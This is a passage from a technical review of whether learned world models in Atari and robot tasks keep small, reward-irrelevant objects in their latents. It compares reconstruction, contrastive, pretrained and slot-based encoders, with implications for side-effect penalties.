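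The probes in the cube task showed that inverse dynamics also captured little about rotation. Its latent gave the cube's position more accurately than that of any other model that used a single method. But the average error for the cube's rotation was 1.52 radians, close to the 1.57 that random guessing would give, while LeWorldModel's was 0.53. If a robot tipped over a jug without moving it far, a penalty based on such a latent might miss the change.

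Tan and colleagues repeated their touch experiment with recordings of real robot arms. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network that received force as an input, with an R² of 0.91 on new tasks. After training to predict only future latents, the R² was −0.16. When the model also had to predict force, it was 0.88. The loss of an available signal during training therefore occurs with real recordings as well as in simulated worlds.

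Small worlds are good for finding causes, because the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. They can't show how often a failure occurs in practice, and Pendharkar makes no claim about that. They could overstate or understate the rate. In a real room, features are correlated, so a latent might retain information about a vase through its shadow or the water around it. Larger models trained on more varied data may also keep more. But a real room has far more than eight variables, so features must compete for capacity as well as for attention during training.

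The largest gap is that none of these experiments plants a feature like the vase, one that is small, rarely changes, can't be restored and has no effect on the reward. The agent can control Pendharkar's bit, and the bit doesn't affect the reward, but it is large and changes all the time. The hearts in Dino change rarely, but they are easy to see. Pendharkar's experiment would need only modest changes to fill the gap. It would use a 64-by-64 image and show the bit in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The agent's action would flip the bit once in a few thousand frames and never flip it back.

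## Readouts from trained encoders: reconstruction against contrastive training

Atari games are well suited to testing encoders because the console keeps each game's state in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read the annotated code of 22 games to find the bytes that hold the score, the clock and the positions of the player, the enemies and the ball. This gave them 308 variables to probe for.

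The encoders shared one architecture but were trained with different objectives, on frames from an agent that acted at random. Each encoder was then frozen, and a linear probe for every variable was trained on its latent of 256 numbers. The table shows average F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy from 0 to 1. A probe has to predict the exact value of a byte, so a position that is off by one counts as wrong.

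| Variables | Untrained | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

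The pixel-prediction model predicts the next frame. CPC (Contrastive Predictive Coding) learns to tell the true later latent from wrong ones, and ST-DIM (Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax) is Anand and colleagues' own contrastive method. The supervised encoder learned from the variables themselves, so its scores are a rough upper limit for the other encoders.

For small objects such as balls and missiles, the VAE did no better than an untrained network, and both contrastive methods beat both pixel-based ones. The methods ranked the same on frames from a skilled agent. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the pixel loss, which hardly rises when a model misses the few pixels of a ball. Their explanation is consistent with the variance threshold in linear VAEs. But CPC did worse than pixel prediction at locating the player's own character.

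Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained on reward alone for 50 million frames. The agents' features averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the trained agent's average game score was zero, its features scored 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the untrained network. These results are preliminary and come from agents without a world model, but they suggest that training on reward can remove a lot of information that was easy to read before.

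### Scoring each patch separately

CPC and ST-DIM both use a loss called InfoNCE. Given a latent x, its true partner y and a set of candidates yⱼ that includes y, the loss is

−ln [ exp f(x, y) / Σⱼ exp f(x, yⱼ) ]

where f is a learned score for how well two latents belong together. The loss is low when the true partner scores far above the other candidates. In ST-DIM, true partners come from consecutive frames and the other candidates from random frames.

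ST-DIM applies this loss to patches. An intermediate layer of the encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch, and each patch covers about a sixteenth of the frame. One loss matches each patch with the same patch in the next frame, and another matches the latent of the whole frame with each patch of the next frame. If the ball is the only thing that changes in a patch, only information about the ball can reduce that patch's loss, however few pixels the ball covers. The second loss trains the encoder to include this information in the latent of the whole frame.

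When Anand and colleagues compared whole frames instead of patches, the score for small objects fell from 0.51 to 0.37. Pixel prediction scored 0.31, so most of ST-DIM's lead came from comparing patches, and a smaller part came from contrastive training itself. For the player's position, the whole-frame version scored 0.43, lower than pixel prediction.

### When one feature is enough

In Boxing, two boxers fight while a clock shows the remaining time. Readouts from CPC's latent scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.15 for the opponent's horizontal position. With pixel prediction, the scores were 0.27 for the clock and 0.49 for the opponent's position.

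A contrastive encoder can remove most of its loss by reading the clock and ignoring the boxers. Suppose it has to pick the right frame from 64 candidates, and the clock can show 120 different times, all equally likely. An encoder that guesses at random has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. An encoder that reads only the clock can rule out every frame that shows a different time. That leaves an average of about 0.5 wrong frames and lowers the loss to about 0.33 nats, a reduction of 92 percent. Learning the boxers' positions can remove at most the remaining 8 percent.

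ST-DIM scored 0.92 for the clock and 0.51 for the opponent, because most patches don't contain the clock. Anand and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods favour features that take many different values, whatever their size on the screen, while pixel-based methods favour large objects. A vase is at a disadvantage with both, because it is small and has only two states, whole or broken. If it is broken in 5 percent of frames, knowing its state rules out, on average, fewer than one in ten of the wrong candidates.

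Researchers call this problem feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by placing two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80. They trained encoders with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two randomly cropped versions of an image, and then tested how well a linear probe could recognise the 20 by 20 digits. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent.

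| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

The small digit stayed the same size, but the encoder learned almost nothing about it when its neighbour was large enough. Crowding alone did not cause this, since accuracy stayed near 99 percent with up to eight digits of equal size. The small digit covered 3 percent of the canvas, more than 14 times the share that a 3-by-3-pixel vase covers in a 64-by-64 image.

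In another test, Chen, Luo and Li added a few random bits to each image of a digit and kept them the same in both versions of the image. A few bits kept SimCLR from learning anything about the digits but had little effect on a VAE. Larger batches are not a practical solution, because the batch size needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. BYOL, which trains without mismatched pairs, failed in the same way in preliminary experiments, so latent prediction may share the problem.

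### Do harder comparisons help?

One remedy is to choose mismatched pairs that share the easy feature, such as boxing frames that show the same time, so that the encoder has to use some other difference. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. They made the comparisons harder by sampling mismatched images that the encoder represented similarly, and by lowering the temperature, which gives such images more weight in the loss.

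Harder comparisons improved the readouts of shape and texture but worsened those of colour. Robinson and colleagues explain how this can happen. If all the candidates share a feature, it can't help to tell them apart, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, every encoder that minimises the loss discards it. They also prove that with ordinary comparisons, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards a given feature, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the feature was kept. Across 33 encoders, those with a lower loss tended to have better readouts of colour but worse readouts of shape and texture.

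Their own remedy changes the latents instead of the images. During training, it shifts the true partner's latent away from the original and the wrong candidates' latents towards it. This weakens the features the encoder relies on, so it has to use others as well. The loss combines this harder comparison with the ordinary one. Readouts of colour, shape and texture improved at every temperature tested. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy rose only from 80.4 to 81.1 percent. All the features in these tests are easy to see and vary constantly, so it is unclear how much the method would help with a vase.

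Anand and colleagues suggest combining contrastive and pixel-based training, since their weaknesses differ. The evidence for this is mixed. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that adding a reconstruction loss reduces suppression but requires too many computing resources for very large models. Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that protected some features but weakened others.

### Atari with hidden pixels

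*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Atari test on 20 games with a random 40 percent of each frame hidden, because robots rarely see everything. ST-DIM's score for small objects fell from 0.53 to 0.21. Hiding pixels during the encoder's training too raised the score to 0.47.

The scores probably dropped because the encoder had not been trained on masked images. Meng and colleagues attribute the drop to masks completely covering small objects, but that can't be the main reason if the mask hides each pixel independently. Such a mask would hide all four pixels of a 2-by-2 ball in only 2.6 percent of frames, and the recovery to 0.47 shows that most of the information was still in the images. Scores for the clock, lives and other displays also fell by more than half, from 0.90 to 0.42. A latent that encodes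 a vase in clean training images might similarly fail to encode it when the camera lens gets dirty.

### Comparing frames from the same recording

Earlier experiments showed that LeWorldModel can fill its latent with backgrounds that differ between recordings. To address this, *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds a contrastive loss in which all the candidates come from the same recording. The candidates share a background, so the background can't identify the right one.

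The model predicts how the latent will change after an action. The loss compares this prediction with the changes that lead to the true next frame and to six other frames. Chen, Hou and colleagues give partial credit to frames with similar motion, whereas an ordinary InfoNCE loss would count all six as equally wrong. They measure motion by optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved.

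They tested the method on a cube task with random backgrounds and on LIBERO-Object, where a robot arm handles one object among several. The table shows the percentage of plans that succeeded.

| Model | Cube, random backgrounds | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 52 | 14 |
| With ordinary InfoNCE | 56 | 34 |
| With motion-guided loss | 78 | 54 |
| With motion-guided loss, without SIGReg | 58 | 14 |
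| Inverse dynamics | 78 | 40 |
| DINO-WM (pretrained encoder) | 68 | 68 |

Nonlinear probes improved too. With random backgrounds, the average error for the cube's position fell from 10.5 to 5.1 centimetres, still about four times LeWorldModel's error of 1.3 centimetres on the plain background. On LIBERO-Object, the latent also showed more clearly whether the gripper was holding an object.

These gains apply to the robot and the object it is handling. Chen, Hou and colleagues treat the other objects in LIBERO-Object as static clutter, and their attention maps show that the encoder's attention shifts from such objects to the gripper. Such clutter would include a vase that the robot has not yet touched but could knock over.

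Even a falling vase would have little influence on the training target. Suppose two frames show the same arm movement, but in one of them a vase also falls. All the moving pixels shift by 10 pixels, and the vase accounts for 2 percent of them. The method's measure of how much the two motions differ is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. With the paper's temperature of 20, the frame without the fall gets exp(−0.2/20), or 99 percent, as much target weight as the frame with the fall. The contrastive loss therefore does almost nothing to train the model to distinguish the two outcomes.

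### Large pretrained encoders

Many robot world models now use a large encoder trained in advance on general images or videos. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues) compared six of these encoders by training the same kind of world model on top of each, using about 60,000 demonstrations from real robot arms. Three of the encoders had learned to reconstruct images. The other three, which the paper calls semantic, were V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2.

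A probe recovered the robot's next action from the semantic latents with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 to 0.63 from the reconstruction latents. A second probe was about 90 percent accurate at detecting whether the robot had completed its task from the semantic latents, and 84 to 87 percent accurate from the reconstruction latents. On latents predicted by the world model, the second probe's accuracy fell to 79 to 82 percent for the semantic encoders and 72 to 74 percent for the reconstruction encoders.

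This is good evidence for choosing a semantic encoder for robot control, but weaker evidence for contrastive training. Only SigLIP 2, which learns to match images with their captions, is contrastive in the usual sense, and it had the lowest action score of the three. V-JEPA 2.1 uses latent prediction. The semantic encoders also had much more room for information, because they produce 1,024 or 1,152 numbers per image patch, while the reconstruction encoders produce 16 or 32. Neither probe tested for objects outside the task. In the predicted videos, Nilaksh and colleagues saw that models with reconstruction latents sometimes added objects that weren't there, while those with semantic latents tended to get geometry and contact wrong. Contact errors are a particular concern for side effects, because a robot usually breaks things by touching them.

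The evidence on small objects is more direct for CLIP, a widely used encoder that also learns by matching images with captions. *DetailCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP became steadily worse at matching photographs with text as the largest object in the photograph got smaller. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), "dog" was among the main concepts in the latent when the dog was in the centre of the image, but not when it was at the edge. The loss is often partial. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), the accuracy of linear probes for the attributes of individual objects fell from about 0.9 with two objects in the scene to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance.

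DINO encoders, which learn from images without captions, seem to do better. *Swiss Army Knife* (2024) compared the patch features of CLIP and DINOv2 on a pair of edited images. CLIP's features for the smallest cat and dog looked like those of the surrounding background, whereas DINOv2's stood out. Small objects remain hard even with DINO features. *When Slots Compete* (2026) used these features to divide photographs into objects, and most of the remaining errors were on very small ones.

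*WALDO* (2026) tested whether features could locate an object in a cluttered scene, given one example image of it. Matching the example's features directly against the scene's found the object on the first guess 65 percent of the time with DINOv3, but only 21 to 23 percent with V-JEPA 2.1, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. With a trained detector added, V-JEPA 2.1 overtook another encoder that had done far better at direct matching, though DINOv3 stayed ahead. V-JEPA 2.1's features evidently contained more information about the objects than direct matching could use. A penalty based on latent distance could also miss that information.

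### Does scale reduce the loss?

Larger models and longer training don't reliably preserve more detail. The largest version of DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, but *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that during DINOv3's long training, the features of individual patches grew more similar to the summary of the whole image and lost local information. The features of a patch showing a vase, for example, would increasingly describe the whole room. The developers added a loss that preserves the similarities between patches. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that one of the resulting models beat DINOv2 by more than 6 points on ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel in a photograph.

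The V-JEPA models also improved after a change in the loss. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the features of individual patches by applying the loss to the visible parts of a video as well as the hidden parts the model has to predict. *Benchmarks and Results*, a wiki page on these models, lists an ADE20K score of 47.9 for V-JEPA 2.1, up from 24.4 for V-JEPA 2. The versions compared also differ in size, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain.

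Nilaksh and colleagues enlarged the world model while keeping the encoders fixed. This narrowed the gap between reconstruction and semantic latents in how well a robot policy performed inside the model. But a larger predictor can't restore information that its encoder has discarded, and reconstruction latents remained worse for recovering actions.

Detailed pretrained features also take a lot of time and memory to use. DINO-WM, which plans with frozen DINOv2 features, had the highest success rate on LIBERO-Object in Chen, Hou and colleagues' comparison. But it took about 11 seconds to plan one cube task, compared with 0.1 seconds for their own model, and used more than 50 times as much memory.

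### Which variables the probes cover

The evidence that contrastive training keeps more information than reconstruction is strongest for small objects that move often, when the loss compares patches. The Boxing and two-digit experiments show that contrastive training can fail badly when one feature or object dominates the image, even where pixel-based training does not.

The Atari scores also come from a favourable selection of variables. A variable is in the console's memory because the game uses it, for example to move an enemy or count points. The memory holds no such variable for scenery that the player cannot affect, or for damage that makes no difference to the game.

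Anand and colleagues also excluded variables with an entropy below 0.6, to avoid testing ones that hardly change. If they measured entropy in bits, this rules out any two-valued variable that takes its rarer value in less than about 15 percent of frames. The benchmark would therefore have left out a variable for whether a vase is broken if the vase were broken in 5 percent of frames.

The closest things to broken vases in these games are the bricks in Breakout and the pins in Bowling, which disappear when the ball hits them. They belong to the miscellaneous variables, where CPC scored 0.71 and pixel prediction 0.70, so there is little sign that contrastive training captures this kind of change better. They are easier to learn than a vase, because hitting them is the aim of the game and happens often even in random play.

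## Failures observed in working agents

Some evidence that world models leave out objects comes from agents built to play games or do robot tasks. An agent scores worse than expected, and its builders find that a ball or a target is missing from the images its world model produces. In 2015, Oh and colleagues found that their networks for predicting Atari frames had trouble with small objects such as bullets. Kaiser and colleagues reported in 2019 that bullets tended to disappear in SimPLe, an agent that trains inside a video prediction model. Ha and Schmidhuber's autoencoder reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one game but missed road tiles that mattered in another.

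These reports mix measurement with conjecture. If an object is missing from a reconstructed image, the latent may lack it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. A low score is even weaker evidence that the latent lacks something, since agents score poorly for many reasons.

### A ball one pixel wide

DreamerV2, the agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), was the first to reach human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour entirely inside a world model. On most games it did about as well as four agents without world models, or better, but it did worse on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that reconstruction didn't produce a useful latent representation of that game because the ball fills a single pixel.

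DreamerV2's settings make this explanation plausible. The decoder's noise variance is 1, and the KL term has a weight of 0.1. If pixel values span a range of 1, leaving out a one-pixel ball adds at most 0.5 nats to the loss. Encoding its position among the 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 image adds 0.1 × ln 4,096, or 0.83 nats, so for a single image the loss is lower without the ball. But DreamerV2's KL term counts only what the model could not predict from earlier frames. If the model can narrow the ball's next position down to ten pixels, encoding it adds only 0.23 nats, and the loss is lower with the ball. Training then has to discover how to locate the ball and how to predict its position at about the same time, and it may fail at this step.

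The model also learned to predict reward, which in pinball depends on the ball. If the conjecture is right, this was not enough to make the model represent the ball. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues stopped one loss at a time from shaping the latent. Without the image loss, scores fell on 51 of the 55 games. Without the reward loss, they fell on 22 and rose on 15. So the model learned far more from reconstructing images than from predicting reward, even if reconstruction left out the ball.

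*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, addresses the same difficulty. The penalty on information has to be weak when individual pixels may matter, or the model won't extract fine details. DreamerV3 therefore gives the penalty on the encoder a small weight and switches it off below one nat per step.

### "Object vanishing" in robot tasks

In five simulated robot tasks, Dreamer's decoder failed to draw small or thin objects in their correct positions. Okada and Taniguchi named this problem "object vanishing". Their agent, Dreaming, has no decoder. It predicts latents up to three steps ahead with a linear predictor, and a contrastive loss trains it to match each prediction to the right image. Each image is first randomly cropped from 72 by 72 pixels to 64 by 64. The table shows average scores for some of their tasks.

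| Task | Dreamer | Dreamer with a simpler contrastive loss | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-catch | 698 | 609 | 925 |
| Reacher, hard | 8 | 115 | 868 |
| Finger-turn, hard | 264 | 222 | 752 |
| Connector-insert | 169 | 304 | 629 |
| Reacher, easy | 947 | 183 | 905 |
| Finger-turn, easy | 689 | 232 | 661 |
| Cheetah-run | 781 | 303 | 566 |
| Walker-walk | 955 | 483 | 469 |

In the easy tasks, the key objects are large enough for Dreamer to reconstruct, and Dreaming has no advantage over it. This is fairly good evidence that Dreamer scored low on the hard versions because it failed to represent the key objects, though nobody probed its latent state to check.

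Contrastive training alone did not fix the problem. Without random cropping, Dreaming's score on the hard Reacher task fell from 868 to 11. When the contrastive loss used the agent's own nonlinear dynamics model instead of a linear predictor, Dreaming scored 232.

Dreaming also lost the checkered floor in Cheetah-run. The camera follows the robot, so the floor's movement reveals the robot's speed. A decoder trained afterwards on Dreaming's latent drew the cheetah but not the floor pattern. Okada and Taniguchi suppose that the robot's posture was enough to tell the images apart, so the encoder did not have to represent the floor. This looks like the feature suppression in Boxing, where encoders captured the clock but not the boxers.

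Dreaming's successor also did better on some tasks and worse on others. In *Dreaming V2*, Okada and Taniguchi (2022) again found objects missing from reconstructed images, this time DreamerV2's. Their contrastive version outscored DreamerV2 on five robot-arm tasks, for example by 327 to 165 at lifting an object, but scored lower on Cheetah-run and Walker-walk. On the hard Finger-turn task it scored 484, while a version of Dreaming with continuous latents scored 858. Both are contrastive, so vanishing objects can't explain all the differences in score.

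In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of object size more directly by shrinking the objects in existing tasks. They cut the ball in Cup-catch to a twelfth of its size and the pole in a balancing task to a twentieth of its width. Their agent replaces the decoder with a different loss. This loss trains each number in a projection of the latent to match the corresponding number in the encoder's image features, and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. On five tasks with shrunken objects, the agent did substantially better than DreamerV3 and several other agents without decoders.

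Randomly shifting the image made Morihira and colleagues' agent significantly worse on these tasks, although random cropping had been indispensable to Dreaming. So we can't say in general whether such alterations protect small objects. The agent also kept DreamerV3's reward and value losses, which help it represent a tiny object that affects reward, such as a target, but not one that doesn't, such as a vase.

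A smaller fix keeps DreamerV3 and adds a loss for predicting future embeddings. Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025) report in *Small Features Matter* that this improved the world model and the agent's performance on Atari and on control tasks with distractions. Better average performance is only indirect evidence that the latent now encodes small features.

### Strong agents with weak world models

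An agent can score highly even when its world model is unsound. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that train inside their own world models. They then froze each model and had an independently trained Pong player choose the actions while the model generated the frames.

The ball disappeared from DreamerV3's frames. DIAMOND, whose diffusion model generates frames directly as pixels, lost the player's paddle. The ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus, and STORM did not respond properly to the player's actions. These are selected clips, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

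The generated games looked consistent when the agents' original policies chose the actions, but a trained agent may hardly ever do nothing. The model could therefore be least reliable when it predicts what happens if the agent does nothing, which is a problem for impact measures that use inaction as their baseline.

Lu and colleagues next trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best).

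| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

They repeated this on 26 Atari games for all the agents except DIAMOND, and each agent's new policies did worse in at least 22 of them.

One possible explanation is that the world model normally keeps learning alongside the agent. It then only has to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour, and fresh data keeps correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not, so this can be only part of the explanation.

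To fix this, Lu and colleagues added a loss on the ball's pixels alone. It averages the error over those pixels, so a small ball counts as much as a large one would. They trained new models on one fixed set of recordings, with and without this loss, and again trained policies inside them. The average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the weight of the new loss using the same kind of test. Someone also had to decide that the ball mattered before a segmentation model could find its pixels.

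### A grasped object that disappears on the way

A world model's prediction can lose an object even when the encoder represents it well. In *Frozen Flows Forget*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a world model that predicts how latents from a frozen DINOv2 encoder change as a robot arm moves objects. The model receives the first image and a goal image and fills in the 64 steps between them.

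The original model never moved the object. After retraining on latents alone, it lost the object partway through the transport. In one example, the object was absent from about step 28 to step 40 and then reappeared in the basket. On average, 68 percent of an object's tracked movement fell within three steps.

Chen, Li and colleagues blame the training signal. A demonstration runs for up to 275 frames, but the loss covered the prediction at only about five of them, so the model had no training signal for when the object should move. The frozen decoder drew much sharper images from the true latents than from the predicted ones, which also points to the prediction step. A penalty computed from the real images might therefore detect a dropped jug even if the same model would never have predicted the drop.

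Their repair compares decoded images as well as latents. With this change, the object stayed visible throughout the example above. Across 100 demonstrations, pixel error fell in both pairs of training runs. In one pair, total predicted motion rose from 11 to 29 percent of the real amount, but in the other it fell slightly and became more abrupt. The repair therefore makes the images more accurate, but the evidence that it restores motion is mixed.

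Their warning about evaluation may matter more. On the five hardest demonstrations, the kind of model with the lowest pixel error was also among those that predicted the least motion. When the future is uncertain, a model can keep its pixel error low by predicting a blurry average in which little moves. A designer who picks a world model by pixel error could therefore choose one that makes every plan look harmless.

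### Success at control and faithful dynamics

No robot acted on those predictions, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider made a similar comparison with agents that do act. They fed each model a recorded series of actions and had it predict the latents many steps ahead. They compared these predictions with the latents the encoder produced from the actual observations, and they call the resulting R² latent rollout consistency.

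The table shows four of their results on CartPole. Unlike LeWorldModel, TD-MPC2 also learns its latent from reward and value. The image-based versions here saw one image at a time and received the true velocities at the start.

| Model and input | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 99.9% | 757 |
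| LeWorldModel, image and velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward with predictions that were nearly worthless after 30 steps, or about half a second. LeWorldModel predicted well from images but still failed at the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may compensate for errors in its dynamics model. An impact measure computed directly from the predicted latents would lack that compensation.

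The researchers tested three kinds of model on three simple tasks and offer the results as counterexamples, not as proof that all world models fail this way. The counterexamples are enough to show that high reward doesn't guarantee accurate dynamics. Consistency between predicted and encoded states doesn't guarantee it either, because if the encoder leaves out a vase, the vase is also missing from the target that the prediction is compared with. The researchers therefore also probe for the true state.

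### Omissions that cost no score

Nearly all the objects missing in these reports, including the pinball, the Pong ball, the Reacher target and the object in the gripper, mattered to the task. Builders noticed the omissions because they lowered the score or spoiled the one thing everyone was watching. If a latent leaves out a vase that doesn't affect the reward, the score stays the same, so nobody has a reason to look for the omission.

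Researchers who check what a world model leaves out may count the omission as a success. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) added visual distractors to six simulated robot tasks. In five of the tasks, the distractors were two wobbling grey boxes that were larger than the objects the robot had to handle but didn't affect how anything else moved. The paper then used linear probes to predict the task's state and the distractors' positions from each latent. The table shows the average R² over the six tasks.

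| Model | Task state | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| LeWAM (their model: latent prediction and action prediction) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Dreamer | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| RecWAM (reconstruction and action prediction) | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Hegde and colleagues mark a low score in the last column as better, which is reasonable for control, since LeWAM's policy did as well as one trained without a world model. But a linear probe could not recover two boxes from LeWAM's latent, although they were bigger than the task's own objects, and this loss did not show in the policy's performance. Dreamer's low average is surprising, because reconstruction is supposed to favour large objects. On one task its score for the boxes was also 0.00.

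The robot can't affect the boxes, so they don't matter for measuring its impact. But a vase that no demonstrator ever touches is just as inert in the training data. Next, Hegde and colleagues want to apply their model to real recordings, which they note are full of such features.

The resulting bias in the case reports could be large. Suppose a set of models leaves out 100 objects, and the reward depends on only 10 of them. If builders notice half of those 10 and one in a hundred of the other 90, they will report about five missing task objects and one missing bystander, although bystanders make up 90 percent of the omissions. These numbers are invented, but any big difference in how closely people look at the two groups would bias the reports in the same way.

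For task objects, the reports may instead overstate how often failures occur, because papers that introduce a repair naturally feature the cases that need it. Okada and Taniguchi concentrated on five tasks because Dreamer lost objects in them, and Morihira and colleagues deliberately shrank the objects in their tasks. The reports therefore don't show how often a working agent loses a task object such as a ball, and they are even weaker evidence of how often it loses an object outside its task, such as a vase.

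## Comparisons: do object-centric models keep more?

Giving a small object such as a vase its own slot could keep it from being left out of the model's representation, but only if the model treats the vase as an object. Three common designs determine what counts as an object in different ways.

### How the models divide a scene

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) introduced the most widely used design. An encoder turns the image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers, and a fixed number of slots start as random lists. Three steps then repeat a few times:

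1. Each patch divides one unit of attention among the slots, with more going to the slots that match it best.
2. Each slot averages the patches, weighted by the attention it received from them.
3. A small network updates the slot from this average.

In the original experiments, the slots specialised in individual objects by the second round. A decoder then draws a picture and a mask from each slot and combines them into one image. Training usually minimises the squared error between this image and the input image, as *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) describes.

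A small object could gain from the averaging step. Suppose the image has 256 patches and the vase fills one of them. The vase makes up 0.4 percent of an average over the whole image, but 100 percent of the average in a slot that attends to nothing else. In practice, its slot may also attend to much of the background, as *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* reports that a uniform background typically spreads across all the slots. If the other 255 patches were split evenly among seven slots, the vase would make up less than 3 percent of the average in its own slot. Spreading the background did not harm reconstruction or the separation of objects in the original tests, but it might mean that the distance between slots barely changes when the vase breaks.

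The loss doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the vase either. Giving the vase a slot reduces the loss by at most the vase's area times its squared contrast, and training will favour splitting a patterned rug between two slots if that reduces the loss more. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes both of the resulting failures, in which models split one object among several slots or merge several objects into one slot. The designer has to choose the number of slots, and the right number depends on what counts as an object, such as whether a tree is one object or each branch is.

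Texture makes it harder to divide a scene into objects. *Spotlight Attention* (2023) reports that plain slot attention could not segment objects effectively in ClevrTex, a set of artificial scenes with varied textures and complicated lighting. Favouring compact regions improved the result by almost 10 percent.

Particle models start with many more candidates. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into patches, typically 8 or 16 pixels wide, and a small network proposes one point of interest in each. Further networks use the region around each point to estimate an object's centre, size, depth, transparency and appearance, which together make up a particle. One background particle describes whatever the visible particles don't cover. The decoder draws each particle as a small picture and pastes it over the background.

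An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 64 particles if the patches are 16 pixels wide, so there are probably enough for the vase to get one. But the loss includes a penalty for every visible particle, which keeps most of them switched off. The rest of the loss is again mostly reconstruction error, with a perceptual term for real recordings. If a particle for the vase would increase the penalty more than it reduces the rest of the loss, the vase becomes part of the background, and the background particle's numbers have to encode both the vase and the wallpaper.

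Mask-based models get object outlines from people or a separate segmentation model, and compute a list of numbers for each outlined region. What counts as an object then no longer depends on the reconstruction loss, but the people or segmentation model might still miss the vase.

### Slots with a contrastive loss

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, removed the decoder because pixel losses can ignore small features that matter. Their model, C-SWM, gives each object a slot and predicts how every slot will change after an action. Its loss is

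H + max(0, γ − H̃)

Here H is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latents, averaged over the slots. H̃ is the same average distance, but between the actual next latent and the latent of another, randomly chosen state. The margin γ is 1. The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the second pushes different states apart. Pixels don't appear in the loss, so a slot for a vase has as much weight as a slot for a wardrobe.

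However, the loss doesn't require every slot to contain information. Suppose the scene has four blocks and a vase, and each block's slot differs by a squared distance of 1.25 between two states. If the vase's slot never changes, H̃ is (4 × 1.25 + 0) / 5 = 1, and the second term is already zero. A constant slot is also perfectly predictable, so the first term doesn't penalise it. Contrastive encoders took the same kind of shortcut in Boxing, where they captured the clock but not the boxers.

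C-SWM outperformed typical models based on pixel reconstruction in highly structured environments, including two grid worlds where the agent pushes blocks. The autoencoder baselines had a different loss and no slots, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes helped. The grid worlds were also favourable, because the agent could move every block, and the model received each block's action through that block's slot.

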